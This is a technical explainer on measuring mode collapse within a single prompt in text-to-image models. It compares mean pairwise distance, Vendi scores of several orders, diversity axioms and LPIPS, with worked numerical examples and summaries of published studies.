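# Within-prompt diversity scores for measuring mode collapse in text-to-image models

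## What mode collapse within one prompt means

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. It also takes a random input, so one prompt can yield many pictures. Within-prompt diversity is how much the images generated from one prompt with different random seeds differ. Researchers call very low diversity mode collapse, meaning that the model has lost kinds of output it could or should produce. They usually measure diversity with the average distance between all pairs of images, using a metric such as LPIPS or DreamSim, or with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains.

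The term "mode collapse" is older than today's image generators. A mode is a region where a probability distribution is concentrated, in this case a kind of picture. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) described mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of generators. A collapsed network put most of the probability on a few small regions and produced only a few prototype pictures.

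### From noise to picture

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion or flow models. Generation starts from a seed, a whole number that initializes a random number generator, which then fills an array with numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The network uses this array and the prompt to compute a direction in which to change every number, and the program takes a small step in that direction. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, write the step as X(t+h) = X(t) + h·v(X(t), t), where X(t) is the array at time t, h is the size of the step and v is the network's output. After a few dozen steps, the array is a picture.

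With this kind of sampler nothing after the first draw is random. Network, prompt and starting noise fix the picture completely, and Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, accordingly write the whole generator as a function g(z, c) of noise z and prompt c. Hold c fixed, and any difference between two pictures has to come from z. (Other samplers add fresh noise along the way, but the seed fixes that noise too.)

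A different z should give a different picture because the training images for a caption vary. The network learns from captioned images, and if it learned the directions perfectly, random starting points would end up distributed like the training images for that caption. People have photographed, drawn and painted dancers on stages in many ways, so a faithful model given the prompt "a dancer on a stage" would return a wide variety of pictures.

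Much of that spread arises early. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated images that shared their first steps and then diverged. The more steps the images shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity. Liu and colleagues infer that the early steps determine a picture's overall structure and the later ones mostly refine it.

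Actual models often fall well short of the ideal. Harrington and colleagues show that two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, produce very similar pictures for one prompt across seeds. They then adjusted only the starting noise, not the models, to make the four images for each prompt differ more. On SDXL-Turbo, the average DreamSim distance within a set rose from 0.262 to 0.457, and an automatic quality score did not fall. The model could therefore already produce more varied pictures, but ordinary noise seldom led to them. Within-prompt collapse concerns the pictures that ordinary seeds produce, so a model can be collapsed in this sense even if it is able to produce others.

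One common cause of collapse is classifier-free guidance, which nearly everyone uses. It runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and combines the two outputs as γ·v(with prompt) + (1 − γ)·v(without prompt). At γ = 1 the second term vanishes. Above 1, the combination exaggerates the prompt's effect, which makes pictures sharper and closer to the prompt but less varied. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved the equations exactly for a simplified case in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. In that case, guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each kind of picture, but it also draws samples towards a single point, the picture that would result from starting with no noise. They derive a limit on this pull, and they found both effects in large pretrained image models. Some collapse can therefore be present before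 a model is trained against a reward.

Reward tuning can add to mode collapse. A reward-tuned model is a generator trained further to raise the scores its images get from a reward model, typically a network that predicts how much people will like a picture. As Liu and colleagues point out, the reward model scores each image separately, so an image gets no credit for differing from the others. The kind of picture with the highest average score therefore becomes more likely until, in their idealised equations, it is the only kind left. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the base model (the generator before reward tuning), which keeps the other kinds possible but makes them less likely. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) sets out a target in which an image's new probability is proportional to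 its old one times the exponential of its reward. Under that target, if two pictures were equally likely before tuning and their rewards differ by 2, the higher-scoring one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other.

Similarity between images is a fault only in attributes that the prompt leaves open. If a model generates ten images for "a photograph of a dancer on a stage", all ten should be photographs, so the lack of oil paintings is not mode collapse.

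### Two other failures

Within-prompt mode collapse means that a model generates similar images for the same prompt, even when the seed changes. Images for different prompts may still differ a great deal. For example, whatever the seed, a model might produce the same dancer for one prompt and the same lighthouse for another.

Images can also be too similar from one prompt to the next, down the columns of the grid. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this failure. A reward-tuned model may give near-identical faces to people whom the prompts describe differently, or the same glossy, overexposed finish to every subject. Such a model might still vary the dancer's position and pose with each seed. Of the four scores the paper proposes, only the one for layout compares images from the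 same prompt. The other three pool images from many prompts, so a drop in them is evidence of sameness across prompts more than within one prompt.

The other failure can be detected only by comparing generated images with a collection of real photographs. For example, a generator may produce many different dancers but none over the age of sixty. *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured such gaps by finding the closest real image to each generated one and counting how many different real images were matched. No model tested exceeded 77% of the diversity of its training data.

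Two older scores belong with this last question, though papers often report them as measures of diversity. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), from Heusel and colleagues, compares the mean and covariance of network features over a pool of generated images (50,000 in the original work) with those of real images. A model that returns one picture per prompt can therefore still do well if the prompts are varied enough. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) defines recall as the share of real images that fall inside the region the generated images occupy in feature space. Single pictures from thousands of prompts can together fill that region.

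### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To score a row of the grid, a program has to express the difference between two pictures as a number. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, because moving the dancer slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels but hardly changes how the picture looks. Most methods instead pass each image through a trained network and compare the outputs.

An embedding is the list of numbers, often hundreds long, that a trained network uses to represent an image. ArcFace, the face-recognition network that Chen and colleagues use, produces 512 numbers per face. Individual numbers need not have a meaning that a person could name. Training gives similar lists to images that are alike in some respect, and that respect depends on how the network was trained. ArcFace, for example, gives similar lists to two photographs of the same person, whatever the lighting.

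A list of numbers is also an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. For embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take lists of only two numbers, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The products sum to 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) the sum is 12 − 12 = 0: the arrows stand at right angles and the similarity is 0. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, since the arrows point the same way and the formula ignores their lengths. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04, 1 and 0 in these three cases.

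### The usual measurement

Studies differ in their details, but most follow the same recipe.

1. Fix one prompt, along with the sampler, the number of steps and the strength of guidance.
2. Draw N images, each from its own seed. Harrington and colleagues draw four per prompt. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, draw twenty and combine them at random into sets of eight.
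3. Compare every image with every other. N images make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four images and 190 for twenty.
4. Reduce the comparisons to one number, either the average distance or a Vendi score.
5. Repeat with many prompts and average the results.
6. Put the base model through the same steps, with the same prompts and settings, and compare the two averages.

The last step matters most because a raw diversity score has no natural threshold below which a model counts as collapsed. With ordinary sampling, Harrington and colleagues measured an average DreamSim distance of 0.262 on SDXL-Turbo and 0.307 on Flux.1 schnell, but a reader could not tell from either figure alone that the images look nearly the same. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) treats a prompt as collapsed when the cosine similarity of its images across seeds exceeds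 a set threshold. This suits the paper's purpose of finding extreme prompts that can identify a particular model, but the threshold is still a choice. Comparing a model with its base model avoids that choice but measures only what tuning has changed, and the base model may already have produced similar images for the same prompt.

The settings in step 1 have to match because they affect the score on their own. When Harrington and colleagues replaced the usual starting noise with "pink" noise, which is stronger in broad, gradual variations across the picture, the distance on SDXL-Turbo rose from 0.262 to 0.296 with the same model and prompts. If a team tuned a model and also raised its guidance, it could not tell which change had made the images less varied.

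Averaging in step 5 can also hide collapse. A model may collapse only on certain prompts, which is why the fingerprinting method has to search for suitable ones. The average diversity score can therefore be acceptable even if every seed gives the same picture on a few prompts.

### One prompt, four collapsed sets

So far, "different" has meant different in any respect. An attribute is one such respect. Albuquerque and colleagues describe a picture of a bottle by attributes such as the bottle's material (glass, plastic or metal), its shape, and whether it is open. They call a set of images perfectly diverse if every value of every attribute appears at least once. They concede that no finite set of real pictures could meet this standard, so they examine a few attributes at a time. In these terms, a set has collapsed in one attribute when every image has the same value for it, however much the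 other attributes vary.

Four attributes matter here. Composition is how things are placed in the frame, including where the dancer stands, how large the dancer appears, and the viewpoint. Pose is the arrangement of the dancer's body, such as the angle of the head and limbs, regardless of where the dancer is in the frame. The colour palette is the set of colours that dominate the picture and how much of it each takes up. Style is how the image is rendered, so the same scene could appear as a photograph or a woodcut.

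Suppose the prompt is "a dancer on a stage" and there are four sets of ten images, each set collapsed in exactly one attribute. The dancer's face, age and costume vary freely in all four sets.

| Set | The same in all ten images | Different from image to image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed composition | One full figure in the centre, seen from the front row, filling two thirds of the height | Leaps, bows and crouches; warm, cold and grey colours; photographs, watercolours and woodcuts |
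| Fixed pose | Standing on the left leg, right leg stretched out behind, left arm forward | Near or far, left or right, from the balcony or the wings; colours; styles |
| Fixed palette | Deep red, black and a little gold, in about the same shares | Placing and viewpoint; poses; styles |
| Fixed style | Glossy colour photograph with a soft background | Placing and viewpoint; poses; colours |

The separation can't be as clean in actual images as it is in the description. A crouching dancer cannot fill the same outline as a leaping one, so the fixed-composition set keeps only the figure's position and rough size constant. In the fixed-pose set, the limbs keep their arrangement, but their outline differs between a view from the balcony and a view from the wings. A woodcut in red, black and gold is possible, but it would be unusual for a model to produce one without being asked.

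Real collapse is also less tidy than a set with a single fault. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues deliberately restricted a face generator, and its pictures were alike in colour, pose and background all at once. The collapsed outputs that Liu and colleagues show share both faces and camera angles. Sets with a single fault are still useful because they show which kinds of collapse a score can miss. If a score stays high on the fixed-pose set, it can miss a loss of pose in a real model too.

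## Two ways to turn many comparisons into one score

The average distance and the Vendi score each condense the 45 pairwise comparisons among ten images of the dancer into one number. The two scores can disagree sharply about the same images even when both use the same embedding, which is a separate choice that also matters a great deal.

### Mean pairwise distance

The mean pairwise distance of n images is the sum of the distances over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs:

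D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs i < j.

Any distance can be used for d. Some authors also count each image's zero distance from itself and divide by n² instead. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) uses this version and calls it IntDiv, a name from chemistry. IntDiv equals D multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so a set of four images with D = 0.667 has an IntDiv of 0.5.

With cosine distance the formula becomes very simple. Scale every embedding to length 1, which changes no angle, and let m be the average of the n scaled embeddings. Their sum is n·m. Multiplying out the squared length of that sum gives n products of an embedding with itself, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) products of two different embeddings, each equal to a cosine similarity. If c is the average similarity over pairs, then

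n²‖m‖² = n + n(n − 1)c.

Solving for c and subtracting it from 1 gives

D = 1 − c = n(1 − ‖m‖²) / (n − 1).

For a given number of images, the mean cosine distance D depends only on the length of the average embedding. If all ten embeddings point the same way, the average has length 1 and D is 0. If they point in many directions, they partly cancel, so the average is shorter and D is higher. Two sets of ten images get the same score if their average embeddings are equally long, even if the individual embeddings are arranged differently.

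Variance leads to the same place. For any embeddings, the squared Euclidean distance averaged over pairs is twice the total variance, meaning the variance of each coordinate (with n − 1 in the denominator) summed over all coordinates. For two embeddings u and v of length 1, the squared distance is also

‖u − v‖² = 1 + 1 − 2u·v = 2(1 − cos(u, v)),

which is twice their cosine distance. The factors of 2 cancel, so the mean cosine distance of unit-length embeddings is exactly their total variance. Variance measures how far the images lie from their common centre. Two tight clumps on opposite sides of the centre can have the same variance as an even cloud around it.

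An average of unsquared Euclidean distances has a similar weakness, although it does not reduce to the length of one vector. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with sixteen points in a unit square. With four points at each corner, the mean distance is 0.91, the highest value any arrangement can reach. With the points spread over the square in an even grid, it is 0.71. If the points were images, four pictures repeated four times each would score higher than sixteen different ones.

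### The Vendi score

Ecologists often measure the diversity of a population as the exponential of the entropy of its species' shares, so a forest with n equally common species has diversity n. Friedman and Dieng adapted this measure to create the Vendi score. Generated images are not sorted into species, so the score uses the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix in place of the shares.

1. Choose a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two images and equals 1 when an image is compared with itself. The kernel must be positive semidefinite, which means that its values could be dot products of vectors. Cosine similarity qualifies.
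2. Fill an n × n matrix K with the similarities of all pairs. The diagonal consists of ones.
3. Divide K by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose line it leaves unchanged.
4. Compute the entropy H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, with the natural logarithm and with 0 log 0 counted as 0.
5. Take the exponential, exp(H).

With cosine similarity, each eigenvalue is the share of the total squared length of the n unit-length embeddings that lies along a particular direction. The largest eigenvalue is the largest share along any direction, the next is the largest share along any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The embeddings of near-identical images have almost all of their squared length along one direction, while those of varied images spread it across many.

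The score ranges from 1 to n because the eigenvalues of K/n behave like probabilities. They are nonnegative because the kernel is positive semidefinite, and they sum to 1 because a matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, which here are n copies of 1/n. If all images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is exp(0) = 1. If every pair has similarity 0, all eigenvalues equal 1/n, so the entropy reaches its maximum of log n and the score is n.

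Between these extremes, Friedman and Dieng interpret the score as an effective number of distinct items. This interpretation is exact when the images form groups of equal size, with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between groups. For example, ten images split evenly between two such groups have a score of 2. If the split is nine to one, the score is only 1.38 because the second picture appears just once.

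Different pictures of a dancer on a stage still have something in common, so their cosine similarities may be well above 0. Ten different pictures whose similarities are all 0.8 get a Vendi score of about 2.4, although a person looking at them would count more than two or three. Friedman and Dieng warn that an insensitive similarity function makes every set look uniform and an oversensitive one makes every set look diverse. A Vendi score of 2.4 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model produces only two or three kinds of picture.

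### Four images, worked through

Suppose a model returns four images for one prompt. Set A has only two distinct pictures, each appearing twice, and their embeddings have cosine similarity 0. In set B, all four pictures differ, and every pair has cosine similarity 1/3.

Set A has two pairs at distance 0 and four pairs at distance 1, so its mean distance is 4/6 = 0.667. In set B all six distances are 2/3, so the mean is also 0.667. The means are equal because the average embedding has a squared length of 1/2 in both sets, so the formula for D gives 4(1 − 1/2)/3 = 0.667 for each.

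For the Vendi score, write out the two matrices. With the duplicates next to each other, set A has

K = [1 1 0 0; 1 1 0 0; 0 0 1 1; 0 0 1 1],

where semicolons separate the rows. Multiplying K/4 by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gives half of that vector, so 1/2 is an eigenvalue. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) gives a second eigenvalue of 1/2. The vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both give 0. The entropy is

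H = −2 · (1/2) log(1/2) = log 2,

and the Vendi score is exactly 2.

Set B has ones on the diagonal of K and 1/3 everywhere else. Each row sums to 2, so multiplying K/4 by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives half of that vector and the first eigenvalue is 1/2. For a vector whose entries sum to zero, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), the factor is (1 − 1/3)/4 = 1/6. There are three independent vectors of this kind, so the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The entropy is

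H = (1/2) log 2 + (1/2) log 6 = (1/2) log 12,

and the Vendi score is √12, or about 3.46.

Set A is an example of collapse onto a few templates. A tuned model might produce only two compositions of the dancer, say a leap seen from the front row and a bow seen from the balcony, whatever the seed. If the two are far enough apart, the mean distance can be as high as for a model that gives a new picture each time, and it can even rise as a model collapses. The gap between the two scores is wider in larger sets. Ten images split evenly between two unrelated templates have a mean distance of 0.556 and a Vendi score of 2, while ten different images with the same mean distance, all equally far apart, have a Vendi score of 6.

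The mean also levels off as the number of templates grows. For ten images divided evenly among unrelated templates, the mean is 0.556 with two templates, 0.889 with five and 1 with ten. If a model went from ten templates to five, its mean would therefore fall by only 0.111, while its Vendi score would halve.

Templates can also tie attributes together. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with coloured shapes, and the same point applies to the dancer. Let the similarity of two images be 1 if they share both pose and palette, 1/2 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. One model returns all four combinations of two poses and two palettes. Another always pairs the leap with red and the bow with blue, and returns each pairing twice. Both sets contain each pose twice and each palette twice, and both have a mean distance of 0.667. But the Vendi score is 2.83 for the first set and 2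 for the second.

Friedman and Dieng found the same pattern when they scored 2,500 molecules from each of several molecule generators. One generator, a hidden Markov model, had an IntDiv of 0.871, above the 0.855 of the original data. But its Vendi score was 250.9, the lowest of all the generators, compared with 403.9 for the data. When they plotted the similarity matrix for 250 of its molecules, they found a number of exact duplicates. The molecules were dissimilar on average, but many of them were in clusters of identical copies.

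Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, compared the Vendi score with the mean number of mismatches per pair in two simulations on artificial gene sequences. In one, they kept the distances between five groups fixed while making each group more varied inside. The Vendi score rose steadily, but the mean rose only weakly and with much noise. Similarly, if an image model varied its five templates more, the mean would rise little. In the other simulation, copies of one sequence gradually took over a diverse population of 100. The mean fell or rose depending on how far the copied sequence was from the rest. The ordinary Vendi score tended to fall if the copied sequence closely resembled an existing one, but did not fall reliably if it was an outlier. Only a variant of the Vendi score that gives more weight to rare items fell consistently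 in both cases.

### The order of a Vendi score

That variant belongs to a family that Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) introduced in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*. Each member has an order q, a number from 0 upwards:

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)), summed over the non-zero eigenvalues.

As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential of the entropy, so the original score is the order 1 score. Changing the order doesn't change the eigenvalues, only how much the small ones count. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) gives the two simplest cases. Order 0 counts the non-zero eigenvalues, and order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

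The table applies five orders to the sets above, which all have a mean distance of 0.667.

| Order q | Set A: two pictures, twice each | Poses and palettes combined freely | Set B: four pictures, all at cosine 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.91 | 3.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 3 |
| ∞ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The score stays the same or falls as the order increases, so a score of order 0.5 from one paper cannot be compared directly with a score of order 1 from another. Order 0 is not very useful for images. Two generated images almost never have exactly the same embedding, so every eigenvalue is usually slightly above zero and the score equals n, provided the embedding has at least n dimensions.

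Order 2 shows most clearly how the Vendi family differs from the mean distance. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of the squared similarities over all n² entries of K, so order 2 is also based on an average over pairs, but it squares each similarity first. As a result, when two sets have the same average similarity, the one with more uneven similarities gets a lower diversity score. Set A has two similarities of 1 and four of 0, and set B has six of 1/3, so both average 1/3. After squaring, the average over these pairs is still 1/3 for set A but falls to 1/9 for set B.

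Low orders give more weight to rare kinds of picture. Pasarkar and Dieng tested collections of coloured shapes in which some kinds were much rarer than others. With four kinds present, one of them very rare, the score was about 3 at order 1 and closer to 4 at orders below 1. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. If a tuned model still produces an unusual composition once in twenty seeds, a low order would give that composition more weight in the score.

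They recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates, but the last row of the table shows that it can miss them. Set A consists entirely of duplicates and set B has none, yet both score 2. In each of the three sets, every image has the same average similarity to the rest, so the largest eigenvalue equals the average of all the entries of K. Infinite order therefore tells these sets apart no better than the mean distance does.

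### Three axioms, and what each score breaks

Examples like these led Mironov and Prokhorenkova to propose three axioms that any diversity score should satisfy when the number of items is fixed.

- **Monotonicity.** If some pairwise distances grow and none shrinks, the score must rise.
- **Uniqueness.** Replacing an item that has no duplicate with a copy of another item must lower the score.
- **Continuity.** Tiny changes in the distances must cause only tiny changes in the score.

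They checked fourteen existing measures and found none that satisfied all three. Their results for the scores discussed here are as follows.

| Score | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | holds | fails | holds |
| Vendi score, order 1 | fails | fails | holds |
| Vendi score, order 2 | holds if no similarity is negative | fails | holds |

(For order 2 they examined its logarithm, which ranks sets in the same way. They list monotonicity as holding without the condition on negative similarities, but the condition is necessary, as an example below shows.)

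Mean cosine distance and the Vendi score can both violate the uniqueness axiom with only three images. If the images' embeddings lie in one plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the mean cosine distance is 0.529 and the Vendi score is 1.89. Replacing the middle image with a copy of the first should lower both scores under the axiom. Instead, the mean distance rises to 0.667, because the middle image was close to both of the others and the copy is close to only one. The Vendi score stays at 1.89. In a similar example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, with embeddings at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 radians, replacing the second image with a copy of the first raises the Vendi score from about 1.19 to 1.23.

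To test monotonicity, they place three embeddings on a circle at 0, 0.6 and 2.0 radians, then move the third to 2.1, farther from both of the others. The Vendi score falls from 1.941 to 1.916 because the third embedding, already more than a right angle from the first, moves closer to pointing in the opposite direction, and opposite embeddings lie along the same line. The order-2 score also falls, from 1.89 to 1.84, because it squares the similarities, which removes the minus sign from negative ones.

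Even without negative similarities, the order-1 Vendi score can rise when two images become more alike. Suppose two images have similarity 0 and a third has similarity 0.7 to each. The third embedding lies almost entirely in the plane of the other two, and the score is 1.93. If the similarity of the first two rises to 0.1 while the others stay at 0.7, the third embedding must extend further out of that plane, and the score rises to 2.01. These counterexamples show that order 1 is not always monotonic, although Pasarkar and Dieng wrote that the Vendi scores satisfy the axioms ecologists use, including monotonicity. The changes are small, so the failure matters more for small differences between models than for a severe collapse.

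Uniqueness is harder to accept as a requirement for measuring mode collapse. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that any score with both uniqueness and continuity must give the same value whichever items are duplicated. Suppose adding a copy of picture 1 to a set gave a higher score than adding a copy of picture 2. If the copy of picture 2 were then changed very slightly, so that it was no longer a duplicate, the second set would still score lower because of continuity. But uniqueness would require it to score higher, because it would have a new item where the first set has a copy. This is a contradiction, so the two sets must score the same.

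Under these axioms, a model whose ten images show each of two dancers five times must score the same as a model that shows one dancer nine times and the other once. Mironov and Prokhorenkova intend this, since they treat diversity as coverage, and a second copy covers nothing new. But mode collapse usually makes some kinds of picture rare before it removes them, and a score that satisfied the axioms would barely change until the last example of a kind was gone. By contrast, the mean distance falls from 0.556 to 0.2 between these two models, and the Vendi score falls from 2 to 1.38. This sensitivity to frequency is incompatible with the axioms, but it is useful for comparing a tuned model with its base model.

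Mironov and Prokhorenkova construct two scores that satisfy all three. For every group size k from 2 to n, one of them finds the k items whose pairwise distances have the largest product, then adds up these products. A duplicate adds nothing because any group containing both copies has a product of zero. Both scores are NP-hard to compute, so no known method stays fast as sets grow, but a set of a few images is small enough to handle.

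*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster alternative for points in Euclidean space. It centres a mound of volume 1 on each point and measures the total volume the mounds cover, counting overlaps once. For two points a distance r apart, the score is 1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²), where σ sets how far apart two points must be to count as distinct. The score rises from 1 for identical points towards 2 as they move apart. The paper shows how to compute it exactly in up to three dimensions. For image embeddings, which have hundreds, it gives a randomised approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the number of points and the number of dimensions. The problem is still open for arbitrary distances. Because the mounds of duplicate points coincide, this score too gives a nine-to-one split the same value as an even one.

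### A test of 21 measures

The axioms describe what a formula does in every possible case, including contrived ones. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) took an empirical approach in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Their benchmark, EmbDivBench, tests 21 measures on three components of diversity:

- variety, the number of categories in a dataset;
- balance, how evenly the items are spread over the categories;
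- disparity, how different the categories are from one another.

For each component, Su and colleagues built sequences of five datasets in which only that component changed. Variety went from 10 categories to 50. Balance went from equal shares to one category holding half of the items. For disparity, they kept 50 categories but drew them from between 10 and 50 broader groups. They checked whether each measure ranked the five datasets correctly, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for a perfect order, and averaged the result over five repetitions. Each dataset contained 10,000 items, either simulated vectors or sentences from Wikipedia, so the benchmark included no images.

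On simulated vectors with 384 dimensions, the mean pairwise distance was one of six measures with an average correlation of at least 0.9 and little variation between repetitions on all three components. It missed that standard when the vectors had 256 or 1,024 dimensions, while the Vendi score of order 1 met it at every size tested. On Wikipedia sentences, the mean distance's average correlation fell to roughly half its earlier value. The Vendi score averaged 0.77, and a measure called Graph Entropy had the highest average, 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using the mean pairwise distance at all and suggest Graph Entropy as the best single choice, followed by the Vendi score of order 1.

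The mean distance measures variety poorly, probably in part because it levels off as the number of categories grows. With many items and unrelated, equally large categories, it is about 1 − 1/k for k categories, so it rises only from 0.90 to 0.98 as k goes from 10 to 50. Noise in the data can reverse such small differences. The mean drops far more when a set of ten images goes from four templates to two, so the benchmark exaggerates this weakness for small sets. The results also depended on the embedding. With a different text model, the mean distance ranked the datasets reasonably well on both variety and balance.

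Graph Entropy can stay the same even when the differences between images shrink almost to nothing, a problem the benchmark could not reveal. For each item, it divides the distances to all other items by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up these entropies over the items. Dividing by the sum removes the overall scale. Four images that all have cosine similarity 1/3 get a Graph Entropy of 4 log 3, or 4.39, and so do four nearly identical images that all have cosine similarity 0.99. Between the same two sets, the mean distance falls from 0.667 to 0.01, and the Vendi score falls from 3.46 to 1.05.

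## LPIPS and differences at matching positions

Cosine distance between embeddings compares two pictures using one list of numbers for each. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead makes thousands of smaller comparisons, each between the same spot in both pictures, and averages them. Despite the word "similarity" in its name, LPIPS is a distance, so 0 means no difference. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) designed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* to predict which of two damaged image patches people would find closer to the original. Researchers later used it to measure diversity, though it is not perfectly suited to that purpose.

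### How LPIPS computes a distance

LPIPS uses a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with one number per filter, or channel, at each position. The calculation has six steps.

1. Pass both images through the same network, usually AlexNet or VGG, which other researchers had trained to name the objects in photographs. Keep the outputs of five layers.
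2. At every position, divide the list of channel values by its length, so that it has length 1.
3. Subtract the second image's list from the first image's list at the same position in the same layer.
4. Multiply each channel's difference by a fixed weight, which is zero or positive.
5. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
6. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

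If aₗ(p) and bₗ(p) are the two unit-length lists at position p of layer l, the formula is

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗ(p) − bₗ(p))‖²,

where Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the layer's grid, wₗ is its list of weights and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If every weight were 1, each position would contribute twice the cosine distance between its two lists.

For example, a layer might have two positions, left and right, and two channels, one responding to a dancer and the other to a curtain. A picture with the dancer on the left and the curtain on the right gives (1, 0) at the left position and (0, 1) at the right. If the dancer and curtain swap sides, so do the lists. The squared difference between the two pictures is 2 at both positions, so the average is also 2, the maximum for unit-length lists without negative entries, even though the pictures contain the same things.

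### The judgments behind the weights

To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph with two altered copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. The alterations included noise, blur, compression, colour shifts, small warps and the typical errors of image-processing networks. They also asked the same question about the output of real algorithms, and collected about 484,000 judgments in total. In the most common version of LPIPS, training changes only the channel weights and keeps the network fixed. The AlexNet version has 1,152 of these weights, and about half ended up at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer and 28% in the last.

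The learned weights improve LPIPS only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over six test sets, AlexNet features agreed with people's choices 68.9% of the time with equal weights and 69.8% with learned weights. Simple pixel differences agreed 63.2% of the time, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Most of LPIPS's improvement over pixel differences therefore comes from using a network trained to recognise objects.

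Comparing two pictures from different seeds is a different task from the one in the experiment. There, both copies came from the same patch, so each spot in a copy corresponded to a spot in the original, and the person only had to judge the damage. Two pictures of a dancer on a stage have no common original, and the same position may hold a hand in one and a curtain in the other. Zhang and colleagues also chose small patches to keep the meaning of the scene from influencing the answers, but that meaning is much of what matters for diversity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) notes that how well such metrics generalise beyond this patch collection is not well understood.

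### History: from image translation to text-to-image

Pairwise LPIPS was first used as a diversity score in image-to-image translation, where a network turns one kind of image into another, such as a street map into a satellite photograph. Many photographs could fit one map, but early networks returned nearly the same one every time. In *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) generated several photographs for each of 100 maps and averaged the LPIPS distance over 1,900 pairs. Their first draft measured distance with plain VGG features, which they later replaced with LPIPS. An older network with added noise scored 0.013, and their own model, BicycleGAN, scored 0.110. Random pairs of real satellite photographs scored 0.262, which they treated as an upper limit because pictures of one place should not differ more than pictures of different places.

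The same experiment already showed two ways to misread the score. A variant called cAE-GAN scored 0.204, almost twice BicycleGAN's score, but its pictures were full of artefacts. People took them for real 13.6% of the time, against 34.3% for BicycleGAN. Zhu and colleagues warned that a high score may reflect unnatural images. Another variant returned the same picture for about 15% of its outputs. Zhu and colleagues left those outputs out of the average, so the variant's score of 0.090 does not reflect its worst failure.

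*Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) adopted the measurement, and *Comparison and Analysis of Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), a survey, defines it as the mean over all pairs of outputs from one source image. Text-to-image researchers use the same score with a prompt in place of the source image. *Normalized Diversification* (2019) used an early related score, the variance of ten images generated from the same caption, computed with a perceptual metric built on a different network. *Diverse Diffusion* (2023) averaged pairwise LPIPS over batches of three, five and ten images. With batches of three, it was hard to tell which method gave the most variety.

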